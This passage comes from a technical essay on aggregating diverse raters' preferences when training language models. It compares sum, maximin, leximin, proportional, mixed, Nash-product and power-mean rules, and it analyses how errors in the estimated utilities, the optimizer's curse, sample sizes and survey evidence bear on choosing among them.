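Later methods often protect groups without giving all the weight to the worst-off group at every step. *APPA* (2026) compares three ways of combining group rewards during training: their average, their minimum, and an adaptive weighting that favours groups with a history of low rewards. The researchers object that using the minimum discards every other group's reward at each step, and that learning may stall once the worst-off group improves. Their adaptive weighting becomes a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal. Adaptive weights can still be consistent with maximin, since the exact maximin policy often requires positive weights on several groups at once.

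*PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's data, which tends to learn the majority's preferences, and trains a copy further on the minority's data. The minority benefits from what the model has learned from other people, as it does with shared features. But the developer needs to know each rater's group during training, and so still has to decide how to divide raters into groups.

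*Group Robust Preference Optimization*, from 2024, gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model predicts badly. Coyne takes its promise of equitable performance for all groups to mean that it treats raters as representatives and not just as evidence. But prediction error is an imperfect measure of how badly a group is served. If a group's members split evenly on every pair, no model can reduce the group's logistic loss below 0.69 per comparison, so the group may keep its high weight even though no policy could please it more. Brodkey and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each group's welfare with its welfare under the best single policy for that group.

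### Giving each group its share of the responses

Another way to treat people alike is to write each response as often as there are raters who like it best. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this population-proportional alignment. Letting a randomly drawn rater choose each response would achieve it exactly, but pairwise win rates don't reveal how many raters have each favourite. They do set a ceiling. Everyone whose favourite is $y_k$ picks it over every rival, so the share of such raters can't exceed

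$$u_k = \min_{y \neq y_k} P(y_k \succ y)$$

The method writes each response in proportion to its ceiling:

$$\pi(y_k) = \frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the earlier example with five raters, adding $z$, a weaker version of $y'$, reversed the Borda order of $y$ and $y'$. Under this method, the ceilings are 0.6 for $y$, 0.4 for $y'$ and 0 for $z$, so the policy produces $y$ 60% of the time and $y'$ 40%, with or without $z$. A group with a share $w$ of the raters can never raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by lying, and usually can't get near that.

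Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured proportionality by the worst-served group. A score of 0.5 means each group's favourite appears at a rate of at least half the group's share of raters. Ordinary reward training and Nash learning both scored 0, though their choices beat a random film about 77% of the time. The proportional policy scored 0.49 but beat a random film only 60% of the time. The researchers also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on simulated preferences. For preferences about writing style, proportionality rose from 0.38 under a standard method to 0.50, with almost no loss in win rate. For preferences about the level of expertise, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

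Proportional shares treat individuals alike and need no common scale of utility, but they do little for a small minority. With V and W, the policy writes V 97% of the time. The three unhappy raters get an average utility of 1.12, compared with 1 under the sum rule and the 5 that maximin guarantees. Proportional shares help most when opinion is almost evenly divided. If support for a response rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, a majority rule switches to it completely, whereas the proportional policy writes it only 0.2 percentage points more often.

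## Continuity and errors in the estimated utilities

The sum rule and maximin can also switch from one response to another after a tiny change in the estimated utilities, even though both satisfy continuity. The axiom restricts what a rule may choose at the limit of a sequence of profiles. A developer working with estimates needs assurance that small errors do little harm. Nakada and Sakamoto (2024), in *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, call continuity a robustness axiom against small perturbations, but it does not bound the harm that a perturbation of a given size can do.

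### Why the choice can still jump

In the running example, the sum rule picks A if the developer estimates rater 1's utility for A at 7.01, and C if the estimate is 6.99. Rater 1 gets about 7 either way, but rater 2 gets 8 from A and 6 from C, while rater 3 gets 1 from A and 3 from C. An error of 0.02 in the estimate therefore moves two points between raters 2 and 3.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that this kind of jump is unavoidable in reinforcement learning when several actions tie for best. The highest achievable reward changes smoothly as the reward function changes, but any method that picks a single best action jumps at a tie. A method that picks evenly among the tied actions also jumps, because even a tiny change in reward can remove some of them from the tie.

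Near a tie, a wrong choice only slightly lowers the score the rule maximizes. If every response's estimated score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true score, the response with the highest estimate falls at most $2\varepsilon$ short of the best one, since its own score may be overestimated by $\varepsilon$ and the best response's underestimated by $\varepsilon$. If rater 1's true utility for A is 7.01 and the rule picks C, the total falls by only 0.01, but rater 2 loses two points.

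### Leximin and priority thresholds

Leximin has no such guarantee. Suppose response X has utilities (5, 9) and response Y has utilities $(5 + 1/k,\ 5 + 1/k)$. Leximin picks Y for every $k$ because Y's lowest utility is higher. As $k$ grows, Y approaches (5, 5), where leximin picks only X. An error of a thousandth of a point can therefore lower rater 2's utility by four points without meaningfully benefiting anyone. Maximin satisfies continuity here only because it treats (5, 9) and (5, 5) as equally good.

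Leximin's advantage over maximin also largely disappears when the utilities are estimates. Estimates almost never tie exactly, so leximin hardly ever reaches its second comparison. If the true utilities are (5, 9) for X and (5, 5) for Y, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, both rules wrongly pick Y about a third of the time. This happens when rater 1's estimate for X is the lowest of the three estimates near 5.

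One could modify leximin to ignore small differences, but its rankings can then form a cycle. Suppose it treats gaps below 0.5 as ties, and three responses have utilities (5, 9), (5.4, 7) and (5.8, 6). The first beats the second and the second beats the third on the higher utility, but the third beats the first on the lower one.

Dropping continuity also admits rules with priority thresholds. Maskin's proof used continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto and separability to rule out everything except sums of transformed utilities. Nakada and Sakamoto replace continuity with convexity, which requires that mixing a list of utilities with one at least as good never makes it worse. With at least three people, the rule then either ranks by such a sum, apart from how it breaks ties, or has at least one threshold. Even a tiny gain to someone below a threshold outweighs any losses to people above it that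 don't take them below it.

The simplest such rule minimises the total shortfall below the threshold and uses the total above it to break ties. In the running example it picks A with a threshold of 1, C with a threshold of 2 and B with a threshold of 4. Nakada and Sakamoto also allow many thresholds. Leximin turns out to be the case with a threshold at every rational number, and a rule with no thresholds is an ordinary sum of transformed utilities. They conclude that leximin and utilitarian rules differ only in their degree of continuity. (Maximin isn't in this family, since it violates strong Pareto.)

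Thresholds are easy to explain but hard to apply to estimates. With a threshold of 3, the rule picks C if rater 3's utility for C is exactly 3 but switches to B if that utility is estimated at 2.99, even if C is worth a thousand points to each of the other two raters.

### How far errors move the mean and the minimum

Write each estimate as $\hat u_i(y) = u_i(y) + e_i(y)$, where $e_i(y)$ is the error. The average moves by at most the average size of the errors, and the minimum by at most the largest:

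$$\Big|\tfrac1n\sum_i \hat u_i(y) - \tfrac1n\sum_i u_i(y)\Big| \le \tfrac1n\sum_i |e_i(y)|, \qquad \Big|\min_i \hat u_i(y) - \min_i u_i(y)\Big| \le \max_i |e_i(y)|$$

The estimated minimum differs from the true minimum by at most the largest error in any rater's estimated utility. The estimate for the rater who is truly worst off exceeds the true minimum by at most that error, and the estimated minimum is no higher than that estimate. The same argument with the estimated and true utilities exchanged shows that the true minimum exceeds the estimated minimum by at most the same amount. If one rater in a hundred has an error of 7 points, the average moves by 0.07, but the minimum can move by the full 7.

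These bounds allow for errors that are all in the same direction, as might happen if every rater misread a prompt. Independent random errors partly cancel in the average but not in the minimum. Suppose every rater's true utility is 5 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Raters | Expected average | Standard deviation of the average | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.58 | 4.15 |
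| 10 | 5 | 0.32 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.10 | 2.49 |

The downward bias doesn't depend on the errors being normal. The estimated minimum cannot exceed the estimate for the rater who is truly worst off. If that estimate is right on average, the estimated minimum is too low on average, or at best correct.

With normal errors, the bias grows slowly with the number of raters. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the largest of $N$ standard normal draws averages at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$. By symmetry, the bias of the minimum is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ for $n$ raters whose errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. For 100 raters, the bound is $3.03\sigma$ and the actual bias is $2.51\sigma$. Recruiting more raters therefore improves the estimated average but worsens the estimated minimum, unless each rater also gives more judgments. Quadrupling the judgments per rater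 would roughly halve both $\sigma$ and the bias.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that separate models for each user become unstable when users give few labels. It measures egalitarian welfare by the average utility of the worst-off 30% of users. In the example with 100 raters, that average would be about 3.84, which is still biased, but less than half as much as the minimum.

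### Which responses the noise penalises

The bias matters because it doesn't lower every response's minimum equally. It is largest when raters are equally well off, because errors can then make any of them appear lowest. If one rater is far below the others, that rater almost always sets the minimum, so errors in the others' utilities rarely matter. Noise therefore biases maximin against responses that treat raters equally, which are often the ones it is supposed to pick.

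Suppose one response is worth 5 to each of three raters and another is worth 4.5, 9 and 9. Maximin should pick the first. If the estimated utilities have errors of standard deviation 1, the expected minimum estimate is 4.15 for the first response and about 4.5 for the second, and maximin picks the second about 61% of the time.

Maximin also penalises responses that the developer has measured badly. Suppose two responses are both worth 5 to each of ten raters, but the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 for one response and 2 for the other, perhaps because raters compared it less often. Their expected minima are 4.23 and 1.92. If the second response were worth 6 to everyone, its expected minimum would still be 2.92. Maximin satisfies weak Pareto on the estimates, but in this case it would usually reject the response that every rater truly prefers.

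A similar problem affects groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) reports that measured gaps in model performance between groups are too large on average, especially when some groups are small. If all groups are equally well off, a maximin method will tend to pick a small group as the worst off. Dropping small groups from the comparison would reduce the noise but also remove people whom maximin is meant to protect.

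Pulling noisy estimates towards the average, as Raj did with rating habits, tends to make the minimum too high instead of too low. Suppose 100 raters' true utilities are spread normally around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same spread. The true minimum averages 2.49. The lowest raw estimate averages 1.45, and the lowest estimate after pulling each one halfway towards 5 averages 3.23. A developer with a good model of the errors can instead simulate many plausible utility tables, take the minimum in each and average the results. In this example, the result would match the true minimum on average.

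### The highest estimate is usually too high

Choosing the response with the highest estimate adds an upward bias under either rule, because a response is more likely to come out on top if its errors are favourable. This is known as the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for normally distributed scores. If $K$ candidates have measured scores with standard deviation $s$, and a share $h^2$ of the variance reflects real differences, the winner's score is too high on average by

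$$(1-h^2)\, s\, \kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. For ten candidates it is 1.54.

Suppose ten responses are all worth 5 to each of three raters, with errors of standard deviation 1 as before. All differences in measured scores are due to error, so $h^2 = 0$. The expected value of the highest estimated average is 5.89, while that of the highest estimated minimum is 5.26, because the downward bias of the minimum offsets part of the selection effect. With many candidates, the sum rule also tends to favour responses with noisy estimates, since those are most likely to have an extreme score. When there are many raters, maximin tends to favour responses with less noisy estimates.

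New judgments of the winning response would give an unbiased estimate of its average utility, but not of its minimum utility. Training a second model on held-out data instead is less reliable. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) found that neither this method nor checks of accuracy, stability and calibration can rule out spurious gains, even when the data come from a randomised trial.

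### How many comparisons each rule needs

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same sample-size guarantee for the sum, maximin and Nash objectives, where the Nash objective is the geometric mean of utilities. Each of $M$ parties, which can be individuals or groups, supplies $n$ labelled comparisons. Each party's reward is linear in $d$ known features, and all the parties' weight vectors lie in a shared space with only $r$ dimensions.

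Their method fits all the parties' rewards together and works out which rewards remain plausible for each party given the data. It then chooses the policy whose welfare is highest under the least favourable combination of plausible rewards. If $J$ is the chosen welfare objective, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the learned one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

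The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. $C^*$ is larger when the comparisons give little information about the responses the best policy would write. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons per party. More parties make the shared space easier to learn, and the only drawback is a logarithmic term in the bound. For the Nash objective, Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$ in the worst case.

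They conclude that the choice of rule mainly determines the social criterion, not how hard the rewards are to learn. This is true of their guarantee, but it doesn't mean that the two rules suffer equally from error. The proof bounds every party's error at once. That bound holds for the minimum, and also for the average, because an average error can't exceed the largest one. If the parties' errors are independent, the average will usually do much better than the bound, as in the earlier table.

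The assumptions are also demanding. The theorem requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B, so each party would need far more than 4,096 comparisons, which few individual raters could supply. The developer must also know which party gave each label, and the parties must differ enough to reveal the whole shared space. The guarantee compares $\hat\pi$ only with policies that always give the same response to a given prompt.

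Zhong and colleagues set the zero point by adding the same constant to every party's reward. This amounts to another assumption, that all parties assign the same value to a response that scores zero on every feature. Maximin depends on this assumption, and the Nash objective also depends on the size of the constant.

In a simulation with 24 parties, 24 features and a three-dimensional shared space, they compared their method with separate fits and with pooled fits, using 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Their method lost the least Nash welfare at every sample size. The separate fits improved with more data, but the pooled fits still lost a substantial amount of welfare, even when each party had equal weight. The simulation optimised only the Nash objective, so it doesn't test whether the sum and maximin are equally easy to learn.

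### Worst-off raters and worst-case reward models

Developers take minima to guard against unreliable rewards, not only for fairness. They often train several reward models and use the lowest prediction. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine such predictions: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The same code could combine raters' utilities instead of models' predictions.

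Models that estimate one rater's utilities should converge as that rater gives more judgments, so the minimum over models approaches the rater's true utility. Raters 1 and 3 will still disagree about the reply on faith however much data the developer collects. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures model uncertainty and rater disagreement separately, but treats raters' scores as noisy samples of one reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also learns a single reward, though it lets raters differ in reliability, and picks the response with the highest lower confidence bound.

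To combine the two ideas, let $\Theta_i$ be the set of utility functions that remain plausible for rater $i$. If the worst case can occur for all raters at once, the cautious versions of the sum and maximin rules score a response by

$$\sum_i \min_{v \in \Theta_i} v(y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_i \min_{v \in \Theta_i} v(y)$$

Under maximin, the two minima become a single minimum over all pairs of a rater and a plausible utility function. In the next table, the estimates for A and C could be wrong by 0.5, but those for B could be wrong by 3 because raters have seldom judged it.

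| Response | Estimates | Lowest plausible utilities | Cautious total | Cautious minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 8, 1) | (8.5, 7.5, 0.5) | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (5, 5, 5) | (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 2 |
| C | (7, 6, 3) | (6.5, 5.5, 2.5) | 14.5 | 2.5 |

The sum rule still picks A, but maximin switches from B to C. A few more judgments of B might reverse that switch, but more judgments would not make rater 3 like A.

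Subtracting a margin for error from every rater's utility is too cautious for the sum rule when errors are independent. With 100 raters and errors of standard deviation 1, a margin of two standard deviations lowers the average by 2 points. Two standard deviations of the average itself is only 0.2, because 100 raters are very unlikely to be overestimated together. Zhong and colleagues' method is too cautious in this way because it takes the worst case for every party separately. For maximin, the margin further lowers estimates that are already too low on average.

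Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, think that relying only on the worst-case model is too conservative and tends to give mediocre results everywhere. The result also depends heavily on which models the developer includes. They maximise a weighted average of the rewards from the most trusted model and the least favourable one. They use the same worst-case model for the whole policy, whereas *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum separately for each response. Taking the minimum separately can never give a higher score, for the same reason that maximin on each prompt gives a lower guarantee than maximin on the whole policy.

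### What the drift penalty smooths

The drift penalty removes the jump at a tie. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and an error changes the reward gap from 0.01 in favour of the first to 0.01 in favour of the second. Without the penalty, the optimal policy switches from always producing the first response to always producing the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution gives the first response a probability of 52.5% before the change and 47.5% after it.

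Xu proves a general version for a bonus that rewards randomness, and the result carries over to the drift penalty because the reference policy adds the same term to the reward before and after the error. When the model gives one response per prompt and no reward is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the share of probability that moves between responses is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

If the reward is the average utility, $\varepsilon$ is at most the largest average error for any response, but it can be as large as the largest single error if the reward is the lowest utility. Adding utilities instead of averaging them makes the errors $n$ times larger, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is informative only for errors below 0.2, so smoothing helps only if the developer accounts for the size of the errors when setting $\beta$.

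Maximin over a whole policy has a weaker guarantee, because a small error can change which rater is worst off. The penalty curves the objective downwards, so moving a share $t$ of the probability away from the best policy lowers the objective by at least $2\beta t^2$. If no utility is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the errors can offset a drop of at most $2\varepsilon$, so the share that moves is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\beta}$.

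As Xu notes, smoothing means that the policy sometimes writes responses even when there is good reason to think they are worse. In the running example with maximin on each response, $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, the model writes B only 87% of the time. Actual training is also less orderly than the exact solution. Some algorithms raise a response's probability when its reward beats the average of a sampled group, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that reward errors can reverse the direction of that update. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the true gap, this happens 16% of the time. Errors in weighting the stakeholders are worst where their scores are furthest apart.

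The penalty doesn't correct systematic bias either. All ten raters valued the two responses equally, at 5, but the expected minimum estimate was 2.3 points lower for the badly measured one. If the estimated minimums equal their expected values, training with $\beta = 1$ makes the model write that response about a tenth as often as the other.

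## Rules between the sum and the minimum

Any compromise between the sum and the minimum has to break at least one of the conditions that single out the sum rule in Maskin's theorem. Rules that mix the average with the minimum break separability, while rules that multiply utilities break full comparability because they depend on where zero is set on the utility scale.

### Weighing the average against the lowest

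The mixed rule gives a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 to the average utility $\bar u(y)$ and the rest to the lowest:

$$W(y) = w\,\bar u(y) + (1-w)\min_i u_i(y)$$

In the running example, A scores $1 + 5w$, B scores 5 and C scores about $3 + 2.33w$. The rule picks B when $w$ is below 0.8 and A when $w$ is above 0.8. It never picks C, although C lies between A and B on both measures. At $w = 0.8$, where A and B tie on 5, C scores only 4.87.

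Bossert and Kamaga (2020), in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian-maximin social welfare orderings*, characterise this family with five axioms. The first four are:

- The weak Suppes–Sen principle, which combines anonymity with weak Pareto. One list of utilities is better than another if, after some reordering, it is higher in every entry, so (2, 9, 6) is better than (8, 1, 5).
- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. Moving utility from a better-off rater to a worse-off one, by no more than the gap between them, never makes things worse.
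- Continuity.
- The composite transfer principle, which concerns the worst-off rater and two others. Taking utility from the lower of those two, giving part of it to the worst-off rater and the rest to the higher one, never makes things worse if nobody changes rank. An example is going from (1, 7, 10) to (2, 4, 12).

The last axiom is the surprising one, because people who dislike inequality would usually object to taking from a rater at 7 to give to one at 10. *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement* (Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Kamaga, 2020) uses a similar axiom for measures of income inequality and notes that the welfare version follows from strong Pareto and Hammond's equity condition. In the example, the worst-off rater's gain justifies the middle rater's loss under the equity condition, and the third rater's gain is then an improvement by strong Pareto. Leximin satisfies both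 conditions, so anyone who accepts it also has to accept this axiom.

Bossert and Kamaga prove that under these four axioms only the average and the minimum can matter. For example, by the composite principle, $(1+\delta,\ 4-\delta,\ 13)$ is at least as good as (1, 7, 10) for every small positive $\delta$, so by continuity (1, 4, 13) is too. But moving 3 points from the 13 to the 4 gives (1, 7, 10) again, and by Pigou–Dalton that can't make things worse. The two lists therefore tie, and the same goes for any other transfer between raters who aren't the worst off.

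The fifth axiom is full comparability, and it fixes the formula. Let $w$ be the utility for which giving everyone $w$ is exactly as good as a list with average 1 and minimum 0. For a list with average $\bar u$ and minimum $m$, multiply both sides of this comparison by $\bar u - m$ and add $m$. The list is then exactly as good as giving everyone

$$m + w(\bar u - m) = w\bar u + (1-w)m$$

which is the mixed rule.

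With any positive $w$, the rule satisfies strong Pareto, so it avoids maximin's troublesome ties. Its choice also depends partly on how many raters are unhappy. In the example with 100 raters, where V is worth 1 to the unhappy raters and 8 to the rest, while W is worth 5 to everyone, V wins if $w$ is above 0.58 with one unhappy rater, 0.59 with three and 0.82 with thirty.

The mixed rule violates separability, because a rater who scores two responses equally can still change which one wins. Suppose $w = 0.5$ and raters 1 and 2 get (6, 2) from one response and (4, 3) from another. If rater 3 gets 10 from both, the second response wins by 4.33 to 4. If rater 3 gets 0 from both, the first wins by 1.33 to 1.17. One person who dislikes everything equally can therefore remove the minimum's protection for everyone else. The mixed rule also requires more information than either the sum or the minimum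 alone. The sum rule works with unknown offsets, but the mixed rule requires both the offsets and the scale factors, and comparisons reveal neither.

Schneider and Kim (2020), in *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice*, characterise the mixed rule differently. They argue that it explains patterns in how people choose for groups, including patterns that standard theory rules out. One example is a social version of the Allais paradox, in which choices between gambles violate the independence axiom of expected utility.

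A more cautious approach is to rank two responses only when the sum rule and leximin agree. Kamaga (2018), in *When do utilitarianism and egalitarianism agree on evaluation?*, characterises this shared ranking with a strict form of Pigou–Dalton and an axiom about combined transfers. Nobody has to choose $w$, but in the running example the two rules rank the responses in opposite orders, so the developer gets no ranking.

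### Multiplying utilities

The Nash product chooses the response for which the product of the raters' utilities is highest:

$$\arg\max_y \prod_i u_i(y)$$

The Nash product rule picks the option for which the product of the raters' utilities is largest. John Nash proposed the two-person version in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. In the running example it picks C, with a product of 126 to B's 125. Doubling one rater's utility offsets halving another's, so a point counts for more when it goes to a rater who has little. Doubling a rater's utility takes one more point if the rater has 1, but nine more if the rater has 9.

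Multiplying one rater's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking doesn't change. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains that, given anonymity, unanimity, separability and Pigou–Dalton, this property singles out the Nash product, just as being unaffected by adding a constant to one rater's utilities singles out the sum. For two raters, the proof is the same as the sum rule's, with division in place of subtraction. The lists (9, 4) and (6, 6) both have a product of 36. Dividing the first rater's utilities by 6 and the second's by 4 turns them into (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5). These are the same list with the raters swapped, so they tie, and therefore the original lists tie too.

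The Nash product is attractive for fitted utilities because a rater's unknown noise level acts as a scale factor. That factor gives steadier raters more influence under the sum rule, but not under the Nash product.

The Nash product has the opposite weakness because it needs a zero point. If the numbers in the example come from a scale of 1 to 10 and the developer relabels it 0 to 9, the products become 0 for A, 64 for B and 60 for C, and B wins. If the developer instead adds 4 to every original number, the products become 780, 729 and 770, and A wins. Neither change affects what any rater thinks. Negative utilities are worse, because two raters who both hate a response can produce a positive product.

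In bargaining, zero is what people get if they fail to agree. A natural counterpart is the reference policy, with each rater's utility measured as a gain over it. The offset then cancels in the gain and the noise level cancels in the ranking, so enough comparisons from each rater would determine the Nash choice without a common scale. But this requires every rater to gain. In the example, the utilities of raters 1 and 3 always add up to 10, so no response or mixture of responses can give both more utility than the reference policy does, whatever that policy is.

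Measuring from each rater's worst response avoids negative numbers. The products are then 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, so C wins. But when the model learns to write E, the response that mocks religious belief, raters 1 and 2 have a new worst response. The products for A, B and C become 0, 80 and 72, so B wins. With this zero point, the result again depends on irrelevant alternatives, as it did with the rescaled sums.

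### Power means and rank-weighted sums

The sum, the Nash product and maximin all belong to one family. For positive utilities, the power mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p(\mathbf u) = \Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The power mean is the ordinary average at $p = 1$. As $p$ goes to 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks responses in the same order as the Nash product. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. In the running example, A has the highest power mean when $p$ is above about 0.5, C when $p$ is between about −0.04 and 0.5, and B when $p$ is below about −0.04.

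Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives the family from a few axioms. As in Maskin's proof, the first of them leave only rules that add up $g(u_i)$ for some increasing function $g$. The next axiom requires the ranking to survive multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number. A small gain for a rater at utility $a$ counts $g'(a)/g'(b)$ times as much as the same gain for a rater at $b$. If changing the common scale can't affect this ratio, $g'$ has to be a power of utility, which gives

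$$\frac{g'(a)}{g'(b)} = \Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.5$, a small gain for a rater whose utility is 1 counts three times as much as the same gain for a rater whose utility is 9. With $p = 0$ it counts nine times as much, and with $p = -1$, 81 times. Pigou–Dalton excludes exponents above 1, which would favour concentrating utility on one person. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) also excludes exponents above 1 for welfare functions in machine learning, and allows different people to have different weights.

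In this family, only the sum and the minimum are invariant to a common offset. The formula for $g'$ depends on ratios between utilities, and adding 4 to every utility changes those ratios.

Rank-weighted sums make the opposite trade-off, giving up separability but keeping rankings unaffected by common offsets and scale factors. They sort each response's utilities and give larger weights to the lower ones, so a rater's weight depends on how well off the others are. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from lowest to highest, A and C both score 28 and B scores 30. The mixed rule is a special case in which everyone above the minimum has the same weight. No rank-weighted sum with positive weights picks C. Sorting the utilities of A and B from lowest to highest and then averaging them gives (3, 6.5, 7), while C has (3, 6, 7), so at least one of A and B always scores higher than C.

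| Rule | Choice | Separability | Survives a common offset | Survives a common scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | yes | yes | yes |
| Nash product | C | yes | no | yes |
| Power mean, $p = -1$ | B | yes | no | yes |
| Mixed, $w = 0.5$ | B | no | yes | yes |
| Rank weights 3, 2, 1 | B | no | yes | yes |
| Maximin | B | no | yes | yes |

All six rules satisfy continuity and anonymity. A developer has reason to prefer a power mean if they think unaffected raters should have no influence and they trust the zero of the scale, but has reason to prefer the sum or a rank-weighted rule if they think the zero is arbitrary. These considerations do not determine the exponent or the weights.

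Power means other than the average also require more information when utilities are uncertain. *Optimal Voting* (2026) studies rules that use only people's rankings and choose the option with the highest expected power mean given those rankings. The average requires only each person's expected utility for each option, while other exponents require the joint distribution of utilities, including whether several people are likely to do badly together.

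### Which rule people choose

If the axioms don't settle which rule to use, one could ask people which they prefer. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked US adults on a crowdwork platform to imagine a local health department choosing between three proposals. Each proposal gave three groups of equal size some benefit, such as shorter waits or more years of life, and participants picked the "best compromise". In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts that showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both.

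| When the two rules disagreed | Chose the Nash option | Chose the sum option |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 | 37 of 216 |
| With charts (range over three conditions) | 145 to 165 of 216 | 24 to 38 of 216 |

Random guessing would give 72 for each. People clearly preferred the Nash option, though they seem to have found bare numbers hard to work with. When both rules favoured the same proposal, people in the numbers-only condition picked it in only 56 of 132 answers.

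But the main scenarios can't show that people favor the product rule in particular. With benefits of 1, 51 and 101, the sum and the product have different clear winners only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, and another gives everyone 51. The second proposal, which is the Nash option, is also the maximin option and the equal split. The product's choice here also depends on where zero is set. If we add 50 to every benefit, the product picks the same proposal as the sum.

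Moore and colleagues also report that people preferred the Nash option to the maximin option when the two differed. They also tested a version of the sum that penalizes gaps between groups, which for three groups amounts to a rank-weighted sum. People preferred the Nash option at every penalty size for which the two rules disagreed. The wording may have helped the Nash option, since an option that leaves one group with almost nothing doesn't sound like a "compromise".

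Other experiments have given different results. Moore and colleagues cite work by Justin Bruner and by Norman Frohlich and others in which participants preferred maximising the total to maximising the minimum. But in a 2023 study by Laura Weidinger and others, people choosing a principle for an AI assistant were more likely to favour helping the worst-off members of a group if they didn't know their own position in it. People's choices seem to depend on the alternatives, the question and whether they know their own position.

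The choice of rule may also matter less in practice than in examples designed to separate the rules. Moore and colleagues applied the sum and the product to three existing datasets, and the two rules disagreed on 15% of cases in one, 1% in another and 0.7% in the third.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment comparing utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare functions, all from the power-mean family. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model wrote 16 candidate consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one. The researchers then used a welfare function to choose a statement based on these predictions. Neither the average agreement nor the lowest differed reliably between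 the three functions.

This is probably because the candidate statements were all attempts at consensus, so one that scored well on average probably left few people strongly opposed. However, when the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's instructions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. For tasks like this, a developer may do more good by including everyone's views than by refining the formula.

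Developers can use surveys to learn whether users would accept a rule, which matters if the users have to live with it, and to identify rules that nearly everyone finds absurd in ordinary cases. But surveys can't settle which rule is fair. Counting how many people favour each rule is itself a way of combining conflicting preferences, and it gives a small minority little protection from a majority that likes the sum. The participants in these experiments also compared dollars, minutes and years on a shared scale, so their answers are little help when a 5 from rater 1 and a 5 from rater 3 may mean different things.

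### Learning the rule from decisions

A decision maker might apply a consistent rule without being able to state it. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) try to infer such a rule from the decision maker's choices. They assume the rule is a power mean with an unknown exponent and, in some cases, unknown weights on the people affected.

In the running example, a decision maker who picks C over A must have an exponent $p$ below about 0.5, and one who picks C over B must have an exponent above about −0.04. Each further choice can narrow the range. With known weights and $d$ people, the number of comparisons needed grows only like $\log d$. This is because the preference between two utility lists can switch only a limited number of times as $p$ varies, roughly in proportion to $d$, so even a large set of comparisons can't produce very many patterns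 of answers. If the weights are also unknown, the number of comparisons needed grows like $d \log d$.

The researchers tested the method on utility functions for 18 stakeholders in a food-donation charity, which earlier work had estimated from the stakeholders' comparisons. They simulated the decision maker by fixing an exponent and a set of weights and adding noise to the resulting judgments. Their algorithm recovered the weights better with more data and less noise. In the test with comparisons, where the true exponent was −1.62, its estimates of the exponent varied more, probably because changing a negative exponent has little effect on the choices. The experiment shows that the method can recover a power mean when the judgments come from one, but it isn't evidence of which rule any real official follows.

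A decision maker could easily follow a rule other than a power mean. With $w = 0.78$, the mixed rule ranks the three responses B, A, C. No power mean gives this ranking, because ranking A above C requires an exponent above 0.49 and ranking B above A requires one below 0.41. Fitting a power mean to these choices would still return an exponent, which the developer might mistake for the decision maker's idea of fairness.

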